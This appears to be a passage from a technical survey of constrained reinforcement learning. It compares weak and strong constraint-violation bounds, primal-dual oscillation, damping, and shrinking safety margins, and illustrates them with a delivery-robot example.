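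Without a known safe policy, the algorithm needs the estimation phase mentioned earlier, during which it may violate the constraints. One learning rule picks policies that reduce cost, while another shifts weight towards whichever constraint is doing worst. For each constraint, the algorithm keeps a running total of the threshold minus the observed cost. These totals eventually grow in proportion to the number of episodes t, whereas the allowance for error grows only like √t, up to logarithmic factors. The phase ends once every total exceeds the allowance.

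The learner then forms a mixture that picks one of its past policies at random for each episode. With high probability, this mixture is strictly safe, even if some of the policies in it are not, and the learner's estimate of the mixture's slack is at least half of ξ_max. The mixture then serves as the known safe policy, and CSTRL runs as before. Since every later policy is safe with high probability, the total violation is at most H times the length of the estimation phase.

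The length of this phase is of order

(H⁴S²A + nH²) / ξ_max²,

up to logarithms, where n is the number of constraints. For ten states, ten actions, ten steps and one constraint, this is about ten million episodes with a slack of 1 and a billion with a slack of 0.1. The resulting bound on total violation may be larger than anything a real robot would reach in its working life. Stradi and colleagues had used the same two-part search earlier, with a bound on its length that grows like 1/ξ_max⁴. Under that bound, a slack ten times smaller means a search 10,000 times as long, instead of 100 times.

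### Exploring at a fixed rate

A simpler idea is to keep experimenting at random, but less and less often. In a variant of the delivery example, slow trips end in a collision 5% of the time and fast trips 20%. The robot does not know which mode is safer. The limit of 0.1 applies to the collision probability of the mode it picks, so every fast trip is a violation. The robot tries each mode once. From episode 3 on, it usually picks the mode with the lower observed collision rate, but with some probability it tries the other one.

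If that probability is 1/k in episode k, the robot tries both modes infinitely often with probability one. Its estimates converge to the true rates and it settles on slow, so the violation probability tends to zero. But as in the earlier example with p_k = 1/k, the violations never stop, because once the robot has settled on slow, each experiment is a violation.

At a rate of 1/k², the robot makes only finitely many experiments, and this may be too few to correct an early mistake. There is a 4% chance that the first slow trip ends in a collision and the first fast trip does not. The observed rates are then 100% for slow and 0% for fast, so the robot switches to fast. The probability that it never experiments again is

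(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)(1 − 1/25) ⋯ = 2/3.

In that case the observed collision rate for slow stays at 100%, while the rate for fast stays below 100% because it includes one trip without a collision. The robot therefore drives fast forever in at least 2.7% of runs, so its violation probability does not tend to zero.

Neither schedule depends on what the robot has learned. If the robot knew that the two collision rates differed by at least 0.15, it could make 205 trips in each mode at the start and then keep the mode with fewer collisions. By Hoeffding's inequality, it would choose the wrong mode with probability at most 1%. Otherwise, it would have exactly 205 violations. The estimation phase in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* also concentrates the risk at the beginning, but the data determine when it ends, so the learner does not need to know a minimum gap in advance.

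### If only the final policy has to be safe

When training takes place in a simulator, the learner may not need a safe policy to start with. The two bounds of Liu and colleagues from the first section cover this case. They are SAH³/ε² episodes if a small violation is allowed and SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) if none is. With ten states, ten actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the first bound is about ten million episodes. The second is a billion with a slack ξ of 1 and 100 billion with a slack of 0.1.

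The difference comes from the safety margin Δ. To return a policy that is within the limit, the learner trains with a threshold of d − Δ. This lowers the achievable reward by up to HΔ/ξ, so Δ has to be about ξε/(2H) to keep the loss below ε/2. The average estimation error after K episodes, which is of order √(SAH³/K), has to be smaller than Δ. Solving for K gives the second bound. If the policy may exceed the limit by ε, the error only has to be smaller than about ε, and the bound no longer depends on the slack ξ.

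Up to logarithmic factors, the first bound matches the best possible bound for unconstrained problems, so a constraint with some tolerance does not make learning noticeably harder. The second bound matches a lower bound that applies even if the learner can test any action in any state.

This algorithm still needs some prior knowledge, because Liu and colleagues give it the slack ξ as an input. It returns a mixture of all the policies used in training. The proof bounds only their average cost, so some of them may exceed the limit, both during training and when the mixture selects them later.

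### Is there a safe way to do nothing?

Assuming a known safe policy is realistic where harm comes only from acting. Stradi and colleagues consider the assumption usually met in practice, because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. One application they mention is a program that bids for advertising space on a budget, which can decline to bid. For driving, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* suggests a rule-based controller that prioritizes avoiding collisions and obeys strict speed limits. The theorems require only that this controller keep the expected cost below the threshold when it drives from the start of the episode, not that it be able to rescue a car from every dangerous situation.

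The assumption is harder to defend for a system that is already moving or that other people depend on. A car that stops in a motorway lane is not safe. If a hospital needs a robot to make a minimum number of medicine deliveries, staying in the depot violates that requirement.

Doing nothing must also cost strictly less than the limit, as the example with a limit of zero shows, and the learner needs a reliable bound on that cost. A rule-based controller's cost on familiar roads may differ from its cost in a new city. The learner could measure the cost again there, as in the version of CSTRL with unknown costs, but those test trips are safe only if the controller is already safe in that city.

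## Totals over training: when safe episodes hide unsafe ones

A learner without a known safe policy cannot avoid every violation, so many theorems bound the total violation over training instead. Such a bound is weaker if an episode well below the limit can make up for one above it. This matters most for primal-dual methods, because their policies can swing back and forth across the limit for as long as training lasts. Müller and colleagues note that practitioners prefer these methods because they need little computation and work with many kinds of policy.

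### The two updates

A primal-dual method charges the policy a price λ, the multiplier, for each unit of cost. After every episode it adjusts both the policy (the "primal" variable) and the price (the "dual" one). In the version that Efroni and colleagues analysed, the updates work as follows:

1. **Policy.** For each action in each state, the learner estimates the expected reward Q_r and expected cost Q_c from that step to the end of the episode. It multiplies the action's probability by exp(η(Q_r − λQ_c)) and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
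2. **Multiplier.** The learner adds η(V_c(π_k) − d) to λ and keeps the result between zero and a fixed maximum.

The step size η may differ between the two updates. For the delivery robot, the break-even value of λ is 3, as with a fixed penalty, so the first update makes fast trips more likely when λ is below 3 and less likely when it is above 3. The second update raises λ when the robot drives fast more than half the time and lowers it when the robot drives fast less than half the time. The two updates balance only when the robot drives fast exactly half the time and λ = 3.

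The robot never settles there, even if it knows every reward and collision rate exactly. With η = 0.1, a start at half-and-half and λ = 0, the updates go through this cycle:

| Episode (approximate) | Probability of fast | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 320 | nearly 1 | 3 |
| 650 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 970 | nearly 0 | 3 |
| 1,300 | 0.5 | 0 |

When λ first reaches 3, the robot is driving fast on nearly every trip, so λ keeps rising. By the time the robot is back to driving fast on half its trips, λ is about 6, which keeps pushing the robot toward driving slowly. Then the same thing happens in reverse. A step size of 0.01 makes the cycle ten times as long, but the swings stay the same size.

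The multiplier also explains why a net total can look good. Each episode adds 0.1 times the excess over the limit to λ, and the cut-off at zero can only make λ larger. The net excess is therefore at most ten times the current λ, or about 60, however long training continues. But each time λ climbs from 0 to 6, the robot accumulates an excess of 60 over about 650 unsafe episodes. After a million episodes, these excesses add up to about 46,000.

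Efroni and colleagues also analyse a dual method, which computes the best policy for the current λ from scratch instead of adjusting the old one. With the same step size, the robot drives fast in every episode until λ reaches 3, after about 300 episodes. It then alternates between fast and slow episodes, because each fast episode raises λ enough to make the next policy slow, and each slow episode lowers it enough to make the next policy fast.

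### Weak and strong violation

Write [x]_+ for the positive part of x, which is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The two totals are

weak violation = Σ (V_c(π_k) − d),

strong violation = Σ [V_c(π_k) − d]_+,

summed over k = 1, …, K. The same distinction applies to regret. Strong regret counts only the episodes that earn less than the best permitted policy.

If the robot alternates between always fast and always slow episodes, the errors in each pair cancel, so weak violation and weak regret are both zero. But every fast episode exceeds the limit by 0.1, and every slow one earns 0.3 too little. Strong violation therefore grows as 0.05K and strong regret as 0.15K, reaching 50,000 and 150,000 after a million episodes.

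A bound on strong violation always implies the same bound on weak violation, but this example shows that the converse fails. Müller and colleagues note that if a car hits a wall in one episode, driving over-cautiously in the next does not repair it.

### Linear programs and an open question

Efroni and colleagues introduced both kinds of total to the study of unknown CMDPs in 2020, but proved strong bounds for only two of their four algorithms. Those two solve a linear program before every episode. They lower each cost estimate by its confidence allowance, so that the best permitted policy always looks permitted, and then choose the policy that looks best.

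This is the opposite of the pessimism in OptPess-LP, and it leads to violations. If the robot correctly estimates a collision rate of 0.2 and allows 0.02 for error, it treats the rate as 0.18 and drives fast with probability 0.556, so expected collisions are 0.111. However, each policy can exceed the limit only by roughly its own estimation error. These errors shrink with more data, and their sum grows like √K even without very safe episodes to offset the violations. The leading term is √(SNH⁴K), where N is the largest number of states that can follow any one action.

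The programs can be large. For 1,000 states, ten actions and ten steps, the first algorithm's program has on the order of 100 million variables. The second algorithm reduces this to about 100,000 by folding the uncertainty about transitions into the costs, but its bound has a much larger additional term. With ten states, actions, steps and possible successors, the leading term of both bounds is about a million after a million episodes. The additional term is about 130,000 for the first algorithm and 1.1 billion for the second, and total violation could never exceed 10 million in a run of that length. (All these figures omit constants and logarithms.)

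The dual and primal-dual algorithms avoid the linear programs, but Efroni and colleagues could bound only the weak totals for these algorithms. They thought this limit came from the optimisation methods rather than from their proof, and left open whether any such method could achieve a strong bound.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) gave a partial answer in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They used an augmented Lagrangian, which penalises the square of λ + η(V_c(π) − d) whenever that quantity is positive. Because the penalty is curved, mixed policies can now score strictly better than pure ones. With known rates and η = 10, the robot drives fast for the first three episodes, while λ rises from 0 to 3 in steps of 1, and then uses the half-and-half policy in every later episode.

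With high probability, strong regret and strong violation both grow like √K when the CMDP is unknown. But this requires the learner to start with a strictly safe policy and know its slack. With that knowledge, it could instead use DOPE, which has no violations with high probability.

Müller and colleagues (2024) were the first to prove a strong sublinear bound for a primal-dual method, using extra terms that damp the oscillation. The bound is of order K^0.93 and requires only that a strictly safe policy exists. But the settings in the theorem depend on the amount of slack and the length of the run, so the operator needs figures for both.

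A primal-dual method by Ghosh and colleagues has a √K strong bound, but it searches for the right multiplier in tiny steps. The number of search steps per episode contains the factor K^(1.5H + 0.5), which is 10⁹³ for ten-step episodes (H = 10) and K = 1,000,000.

### A multiplier with two values

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) changes the multiplier update to achieve √K strong regret and violation without linear programs or damping. After each episode, the learner evaluates its policy using cost estimates lowered by their allowances. If the policy still appears to exceed the limit, the learner sets the multiplier to (H + 1)/ξ, where ξ is the largest slack any policy attains. Otherwise, it sets the multiplier to zero.

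For the delivery robot, H = 1 and ξ = 0.1, so the multiplier λ is either 20 or 0. The table compares the scores under these two values with those under the "correct" multiplier of 3. Each score is the reward minus λ times (cost minus limit).

| Policy | Cost minus limit | Score with λ = 3 | Score with λ = 20 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Half-and-half | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
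| Always fast | +0.1 | 0.7 | −1.0 |

With λ = 3, all policies score the same, so a learner that alternates between always fast and always slow loses nothing by this measure. With the two-valued multiplier, always fast scores 1.7 lower than the half-and-half policy, and always slow scores 0.3 lower. Being under the limit adds nothing to a very safe policy's score, and an unsafe policy's penalty is larger than any reward it can gain. Both errors therefore lower the score, so they add up instead of cancelling.

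Stradi and colleagues then use an existing policy-optimisation algorithm whose total loss grows only like √K, even if the scores change arbitrarily between episodes. Such a learner cannot alternate forever, because alternating would lose 1 per episode on average. When the costs are estimated, the argument still holds apart from estimation errors, whose sum also grows like √K.

The "+1" in the multiplier is for the violation bound. A multiplier of H/ξ is already large enough that violating the constraint gains no more reward than it loses in penalty. The remaining 1/ξ adds a further penalty to each unit of violation, so the bound on total loss also limits total violation. The loss bound itself contains a factor of 1/ξ, which cancels, so the violation bound does not get worse as the slack ξ shrinks, although the regret bound does. The learner has to be given ξ because it appears in the multiplier.

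The rate is the best possible in K, but the other factors are large. With ten states, ten actions and ten steps per episode, the leading term of the violation bound is about 316,000√K, which drops below the trivial maximum of 10K only after a billion episodes.

### The oscillation in simulation

Müller and colleagues tested their damped algorithm and the undamped primal-dual method on a randomly generated CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made reward and safety conflict because, if both had been drawn at random, they would have been nearly unrelated, the constraint would have been easy to satisfy, and no oscillation would have appeared. They tried six parameter settings for each algorithm and reported the best, averaged over five runs.

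The undamped method kept violating the constraint throughout training, while the damped method's oscillations shrank and its policies converged. The undamped method did better on weak regret and weak violation but worse on both strong totals. Its strong totals could look sublinear on a plot, and only the costs of the individual policies showed that the oscillation persisted. As in the delivery robot example, changing the learning rate changed the speed of the oscillation but not its size.

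The experiment shows that the undamped method can fail in practice, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem. Müller and colleagues chose the parameters by trial and error because the benefit would have taken many episodes to appear with the values from the proof. Five runs on such a small problem also provide little evidence of how often oscillations would occur on larger problems.

### From a total to a fraction of episodes

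As explained earlier, if strong violation over K episodes is at most V, at most V/ε policies can exceed the limit by ε or more, since each adds at least ε to the total. If n policies do so, their share of all episodes is

n/K ≤ V/(εK).

The left-hand side is the probability that an episode drawn at random from the K is ε-unsafe. If the bound V holds only with probability 1 − δ, the probability of drawing an ε-unsafe episode is at most δ + V/(εK). With δ = 1/K, this tends to zero whenever V grows more slowly than K. A bound on weak violation does not guarantee this limit, because safe episodes contribute negative amounts that can cancel the violations in unsafe ones.

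The exponent strongly affects how quickly the fraction shrinks. The table sets all constants to 1 and uses ε = 0.01, which for the delivery robot means 0.11 or more expected collisions.

| Bound on strong violation | Unsafe episodes allowed in the first million | Allows less than 100% after | Allows 10% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| K^0.93 | all | 4 × 10²⁸ episodes | 7 × 10⁴² episodes |
| K^(6/7) | all | 10¹⁴ episodes | 10²¹ episodes |
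| √K | 100,000 | 10,000 episodes | 1,000,000 episodes |
| 1 | 100 | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes |

At a million episodes, K^0.93 is about 380,000, and dividing by 0.01 gives a bound of 38 million unsafe episodes out of one million. The theorem establishes that a strong bound is possible, but it gives an operator no usable number. The second row is a later rate by Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues. The last row is from *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026), which uses damping and a shrinking safety margin to prove a bound that is constant up to logarithmic factors.

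Setting the constant to 1 makes all of these results look better than they are. For the problem with ten states, ten actions and ten steps, the leading term of the first linear-programming bound by Efroni and colleagues is 1,000√K. With ε = 0.01, this rules nothing out until K reaches 10¹⁰. For the two-valued multiplier, K must reach 10¹⁵.

The calculation so far tolerates small excesses, but a learner can achieve strict safety in most episodes by training with a lower threshold, as Müller and colleagues point out. If it lowers the threshold by ε, only policies that exceed the lowered threshold by more than ε violate the original limit, and there are at most V/ε of them. For V = √K and a million episodes, a margin of K^(−1/4), or about 0.032, leaves at most 3.2% of episodes in violation. This margin reduces what the robot's best permitted policy earns from 0.7 to 0.605. For V = K^0.93, the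 same method gives a margin of 0.62, more than six times the robot's limit.

### No guarantee for a named episode

A total does not determine which episodes are unsafe. Suppose the delivery robot's strong violation is 1,000 after a million episodes, as a √K bound with a constant of 1 allows. Each of these histories is possible:

- The robot drives fast on every trip in 10,000 episodes and never violates the limit otherwise.
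- It exceeds the limit by 0.01 in each of the last 100,000 episodes.
- It exceeds the limit by 0.001 in every episode.

In the second history, a hospital that takes over the robot at the end of training receives an unsafe policy. This history would also satisfy a √k bound after every episode k, so checking the bound throughout training would not rule it out. In the third history, the policy-level violation probability with no tolerance is 1 in every episode. The optimistic linear-programming methods behave similarly, although their excess shrinks over time. Even with a positive tolerance, p_k need not tend to zero, as in the earlier example with violations at the perfect squares.

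The operator can still get a guarantee for a single policy by drawing a random number between 1 and one million before training starts and saving only the policy from that episode. If the strong violation is at most 1,000, this policy has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the limit by 0.01 or more. For the alternating robot, this procedure returns an always-fast policy half the time. Even with the bound, a 10% chance of a bad policy may be too high for a robot that will run it for years, and the policy may come from early in training, when policies earned little reward.

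### What papers mean by "zero violation"

The position of the positive part in the formula usually shows what a paper guarantees. The last column applies each requirement to the robot that alternates between always fast and always slow.

| Formula | What must be small or satisfied | Alternating robot |
|---|---|---|
| [Σ (V_c(π_k) − d)]_+ | net violation over training | 0 |
| Σ [V_c(π_k) − d]_+ | strong violation over training | 0.05K |
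| V_c(π_k) ≤ d for every k | every policy used | fails every second time |
| V_c(π̄) ≤ d | one averaged policy π̄ | satisfied |

Papers that use a utility with a minimum level b write b − V instead of V_c − d, but the bracket has the same meaning. If the bracket encloses the sum or an average over time, safe episodes can offset unsafe ones.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues use two of these definitions in one paper. Their "zero constraint violation" means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies the limit. OptPess-LP provides this guarantee. Their "bounded constraint violation", which has the bracket outside the sum, applies to a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual. This algorithm is given the cost of a strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. It tightens the threshold by an amount that shrinks over time, and the tightening offsets the errors in the total. Zuo and colleagues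 note that the policies can still oscillate under this scheme.

"Bounded" here means the total does not grow with K. With ten states, ten actions, ten steps and a slack of 1, the bound is more than a billion, even without constants and logarithms.

In *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021) put a function of the average cost over all time steps so far inside the bracket. They explain in a footnote that "zero" means an average violation of order 1/T after T steps, so the total stays bounded, and that the agent can still violate constraints early in learning. They argue that a long-run average is natural for a task without episodes. This is reasonable for an energy budget, but it would let a robot offset its collisions with a month in which it has none.

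The zero-violation guarantee in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) applies to the policy the algorithm returns, not to the policies it produces along the way. The algorithm learns from a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action. It tightens the constraint slightly, averages how often its successive solutions take each action in each state, and derives the returned policy from that average. Averaging always fast with always slow in this way gives the half-and-half policy, which is safe even though one of its components is not. The result is useful for training in a simulator, and the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the best reward.

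The word "hard" can also mislead. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, call weak violation "soft" and strong violation "hard", but they state that their bounds on either total do not imply that each episode is safe.

Their paper also shows why one should check which policies the sum includes. It goes beyond finite models to continuous states, assuming that a small number of features determine the transitions. The learner has to discover these features, so it sometimes takes random actions. The strong violation of the policies it computes grows like √K, but this total leaves out the random actions. If the total covers policies that mix in the random actions, and the learner explores less and less often, the best bound they prove is of order K^(7/8). With constants of 1, that is about 178,000 after a million episodes, compared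 with 1,000 for √K. An operator who trains a robot outside a simulator needs the larger figure, because collisions during exploration are real.

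## Making the current policy safe: damped updates and shrinking margins

A bound on total violation does not show that the policy in use at the end of training is safe. For a primal-dual method, the policy has to stop oscillating and settle below the limit. Damped updates stop the oscillation but leave the policy slightly above the limit, so the learner also needs a safety margin.

### Damping both updates

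Müller and colleagues damp the primal-dual method by adding two terms to its objective. The method looks for a policy π that maximises, and a multiplier λ that minimises,

V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d) + τ(E(π) + λ²/2).

Here E(π) is the policy's entropy, which is highest when the policy chooses every action equally often, and τ sets the strength of the damping. Both updates change slightly:

1. **Policy.** The learner adds −τ ln π(a) to the score of each action a, and does the same for later steps, before it reweights the actions. An action with a probability of 1% gets a bonus of 4.6τ, and one with a probability of 99% gets almost nothing.
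2. **Multiplier.** The learner multiplies λ by 1 − ητ before adding η(V_c(π_k) − d), where η is the step size.

The bonus pushes a robot that almost always drives fast back towards mixing, and the shrinking lowers a high multiplier. In the undamped method, all the delivery robot's policies score the same at λ = 3, so nothing keeps it at the half-and-half policy. With the two extra terms, the method has a single resting point, a policy π_τ with a multiplier λ_τ.

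The proof measures the distance to this point with a potential function,

Φ_k = D(π_τ, π_k) + (λ_τ − λ_k)²/2.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The proof sums D over the steps of an episode and weights each state by how often π_τ visits it.

For the delivery robot, let p be the current probability of driving fast and p_τ the probability at rest. In each episode, the multiplier update changes the second part of Φ by about 0.2η(p − p_τ)(λ − λ_τ), because driving too fast pushes λ up. The policy update changes the first part by the same amount with the opposite sign, because a high λ pushes p down. Without damping, these are the only changes, apart from small errors due to the finite step size. The potential therefore stays near its starting value of 4.5 and moves back and forth between its two parts, which is the cycle described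 in the previous section.

Damping subtracts at least about ητΦ from the potential Φ in each episode, so Φ shrinks geometrically. With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, Φ shrinks by at least 0.1% per episode and falls from about 4.5 to 0.0002 or less after 10,000 episodes.

### A resting point above the limit

At rest, the multiplier loses ητλ_τ in each episode and gains η times the policy's excess cost. As long as λ_τ is positive and below its cap, these must balance, so

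V_c(π_τ) − d = τλ_τ.

The right-hand side is positive whenever the limit lowers the achievable reward, so the damped method converges to a policy that violates the limit. The table shows where the robot's policy converges if it knows all rewards and collision rates.

| τ | Probability of fast at rest | Expected collisions at rest | Episodes for Φ to halve, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.197 | 70 |
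| 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.130 | 700 |
| 0.001 | 0.515 | 0.103 | 7,000 |

Weaker damping brings the resting point closer to the limit, but the robot takes longer to reach it. Weaker damping also requires smaller steps. At τ = 0.0001 and η = 0.1, the errors from finite steps outweigh the damping and the robot keeps oscillating. In the general bound, these errors add a term of order η/τ to the potential.

### Last-iterate convergence and its price

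A method is last-iterate convergent if, as k grows,

V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k) → 0 and [V_c(π_k) − d]_+ → 0,

where π* is the best permitted policy. This definition, from Müller and colleagues, excludes the robot that alternates between always fast and always slow. It still allows every policy to exceed the limit, as in the earlier example with an excess of 1/k. A robot that lowers τ slowly enough for its policy to keep up is a natural case of this. Its excess is about 3τ, which tends to zero but never gets there.

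Proofs of last-iterate convergence usually bound the time until both errors are at most ε. Müller and colleagues prove a bound on the order of ε⁻¹⁰ updates when the learner has exact values for every policy. If it has to estimate the values from its own episodes, the bound rises to the order of ε⁻¹⁴ episodes. For ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁴ episodes even with all other factors set to 1.

In September 2026, Tran and colleagues reduced the exponent from 14 to 6, which gives a million episodes for ε = 0.1. Most of the improvement comes from a better bound on the excess at the resting point. Müller and colleagues had bounded it by τλ_max plus a term of order 1/λ_max, where λ_max is the cap on the multiplier. To make both parts as small as ε, they had to raise the cap in proportion to 1/ε and lower τ in proportion to ε². Tran and colleagues keep the cap at 2H ln(eA)/ξ, where H is the episode length,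 A the number of actions and ξ the slack, which is about 34 for the robot. They prove that λ_τ is always strictly below this cap, so the excess at the resting point is exactly τλ_τ, and τ only has to shrink in proportion to ε.

Their bound on the excess of the last policy is

H^(3/2) √(2Φ_K) + τH(1 + τ ln A)/ξ.

The exponent 6 follows from this formula. For an excess of order ε, the potential must be of order ε². Estimation errors enter the potential divided by τ, so they must be of order ε³. These errors shrink like 1/√K, so reaching that order takes about ε⁻⁶ episodes.

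The remaining factors still bring the bound to about 10²⁸ episodes, up to constants and logarithms, for ten states, ten actions, ten steps, a slack of 1 and ε = 0.1. The exponent on ε applies only if the learner reuses all its past data. If it evaluates each policy with fresh episodes, the bound grows like ε⁻¹⁰.

Tran and colleagues also extend the result to problems with very many states, provided that rewards, costs and transitions are linear in a known list of features, or that a sufficiently rich class of functions can represent the values. The number of episodes then depends on the number of features, or on the complexity of that class, instead of the number of states. The learner can't store a separate probability for every state, so after each update it fits a compact formula to the new policy. Because of the fitting error, the guaranteed accuracy can't be finer than order H^(5/3)ε_act^(1/3)/ξ^(1/3),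 where ε_act measures how much progress is lost in the fit. With H = 10 steps, a slack ξ of 1 and an ε_act of 0.001, this limit is 4.6 on a scale where costs range from 0 to 10.

Their experiment ran 15,000 policy updates on a small synthetic problem. The curves eventually became much flatter with damping than without it. They plotted single runs because averaging across runs can hide oscillations, but a comparison over 30 runs also showed smaller fluctuations with damping. These results support the mechanism, but they don't test the extension to large state spaces, because the problem was small enough to solve exactly.

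### Faster rates when the values are exact

Some analyses count gradient evaluations instead of episodes. Their main theorems assume that the learner can compute the exact value of any policy, as it could with a known model, so the theorems don't cover what happens while the learner explores.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, penalise the square of the violation, as in the method that brought the delivery robot to half-and-half after three episodes. They solve each penalised problem approximately by gradient steps and reach accuracy ε after about ε⁻⁶ gradient evaluations. They also assume that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. This removes the difficulty of reaching remote states, but the assumption fails for a robot that always starts at its depot. For policies built from features,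 the theorem requires an approximation error of order ε¹⁶, which at ε = 0.1 is 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

In a small grid world, they tuned each method by grid search. Their method converged smoothly, while the method of Müller and colleagues did not reach the optimal policy.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, drops the assumption about starting states. It builds on dual descent, the dual method from the previous section. Without an entropy term, the robot's best policy switches from always driving fast to always driving slow at λ = 3. With the entropy term at τ = 0.01, its probability of driving fast falls gradually, from 0.88 at λ = 2.9 to 0.12 at λ = 3.1. A small change in the multiplier therefore changes the policy only moderately, so the learner can start each search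 from its previous policy.

This is why a single policy update per multiplier update is enough. The resulting primal-dual method needs about ε⁻⁵ gradient evaluations, or ε^(−3.5) if the first policy is already nearly optimal for the first multiplier. With n policy updates per multiplier update, the exponent falls to 2 + 3/2ⁿ. For ε = 0.01 and all other factors set to 1, the count drops from ten billion to ten million for n = 1, and approaches 10,000 as n grows. These counts are not directly comparable to the ε⁻⁶ episodes of Tran and colleagues, because an exact gradient evaluation uses no episodes.

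None of these methods includes a safety margin, so all the theorems allow the final policy to exceed the limit by up to ε.

### How fast a margin should shrink

With a safety margin Δ_k, the learner trains as if the threshold were d − Δ_k. At rest, the excess becomes τλ_τ − Δ_k. For the robot with τ = 0.01, a margin of 0.03 lowers expected collisions at rest from 0.130 to exactly 0.1. A margin of 0.04 lowers them to 0.090 and lowers the reward to 0.67. Any further tightening lowers the reward by about three times as much as it lowers expected collisions.

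A permanent margin would reduce reward permanently, so the margin has to shrink, but no faster than the error it covers. Suppose the robot's remaining error always adds 0.1/k^(1/3) to its expected collisions in episode k. The table compares four margins over a million episodes. The last column shows the reward lost to the tighter threshold, before counting the effect of the error.

| Margin in episode k | Episodes above the limit | Reward given up |
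|---|---|---|
| 0.2/k^(1/2) | all after episode 64 | 1,200 |
| 0.2/k^(1/3) | none | 9,000 |
| 0.2/k^(1/6) | none | 72,000 |
| 0.02 throughout | the first 124 | 60,000 |

The margin in the first row starts out twice as large as the error but shrinks faster, so the robot eventually violates the limit in every episode. The second margin is always twice as large as the error. The third is also safe, but loses eight times as much reward as the second. The constant margin loses less reward than the third over a million episodes, but its loss grows in proportion to the length of training and overtakes the third's after about three million episodes.

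If the margin and the error shrink at the same rate, whether the policy is safe depends on their constants. For example, a margin of 0.05/k^(1/3) would leave the robot above the limit in every episode. A designer who knows the error's rate but not its size therefore has to choose a margin that shrinks more slowly or has a large constant.

### Margins that offset a total

OptPess-PrimalDual, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, tightens the threshold by

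Δ_k ≈ 5H²√(S³A) · √(ln(k/δ′)/k),

where S is the number of states and δ′ is the failure probability δ divided by 16S²AH. The learner underestimates costs on purpose to encourage exploration, so all the caution comes from the margin. Over K episodes, the estimation errors and the growth of the multiplier add up to order √K. The margins do too, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues choose the factor 5 so that the margins cancel the leading terms. Given the cost of a strictly safe policy, the net violation then stays below a constant with probability at least 1 − δ, while regret is of order H³√(S³AK)/ξ.

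The cancellation works only for the total over all episodes. In each episode, OptPess-PrimalDual runs an optimal policy for the current multiplier that picks a single action in each state, so each of the delivery robot's policies is either always fast or always slow. Since regret grows more slowly than K and net violation stays bounded, the share of fast episodes must approach one half. Each fast episode has twice the permitted number of expected collisions. The margin keeps the share below one half only for a while. With δ = 0.01, the robot's margin is still 0.035 after a million episodes, which corresponds to driving fast in about a third of episodes.

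For larger problems, the margin remains too large to be useful for much longer. With ten states, ten actions, ten steps and δ = 0.01, it is still about 285 after a million episodes, while the maximum cost of an episode is 10. If the slack is 1, the margin takes about 450 billion episodes to fall below half the slack. Until then, the tightened problem may have no solution, and the proof allows for the largest possible violation in each episode.

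Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, use a similar margin but explore differently. Their algorithm, Safe PSRL, starts with a prior distribution over possible transition probabilities and updates it with Bayes' rule. Before each episode it draws one model from the updated distribution, computes the best policy for that model and the current multiplier, and runs that policy. The margin is of order H^(1.5)S√(A/k), up to logarithms. With ten states and ten steps, the margin's leading factor is a tenth of that in OptPess-PrimalDual.

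The theorem again combines regret of order √K with a constant bound on net violation, but both are averages over the prior as well as over the learner's data. Violations can therefore cancel between environments as well as between episodes. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be working in either of two cities. If it exceeds the limit by 0.05 on every trip in one city and stays 0.05 below it on every trip in the other, its expected net violation is zero, so the bound does not protect the operator in the first city.

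Kalagarla and colleagues assume that the prior is correct, that rewards and costs are known, and that every model the prior allows has a policy whose cost is at most some known value below the threshold. They report that Safe PSRL outperforms OptPess-PrimalDual and DOPE in simulation. Unlike DOPE, however, Safe PSRL does not keep every policy within the limit. The delivery robot's state never changes, so Safe PSRL would have no transition model to sample and would alternate between always fast and always slow, as OptPess-PrimalDual does.

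### A margin for every episode

FlexDOME, the 2026 algorithm by Zuo and colleagues, combines a shrinking margin with damping that also weakens over time. In episode k, the step size is k^(−5/6) and the damping strength τ_k is k^(−1/6). The margin is

Δ_k = C · k^(−1/6) · (ln(4SAHk/δ))^(1/4),

where C depends on the size of the problem and the slack. Once the margin is at most half the slack, the excess in episode k is at most the positive part of

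H^(3/2) √(2Φ_k) + 4Hτ_k/ξ − Δ_k.

The terms before the margin come from four sources of error:

- The effect of the starting point shrinks like k^(−1/2).
- The effect of finite steps shrinks like k^(−1/3).
- Estimation error shrinks like k^(−1/6), up to logarithms.
- The bias from damping also shrinks like k^(−1/6).

Zuo and colleagues give each source a share of the margin. The first two sources shrink faster than their shares, so they can cause an excess in only finitely many episodes. The other two shrink at about the same rate as the margin, which is why the schedule includes a logarithm and a large constant. After some finite episode, the whole expression is never positive. With probability at least 1 − δ, strong violation therefore grows at most logarithmically.

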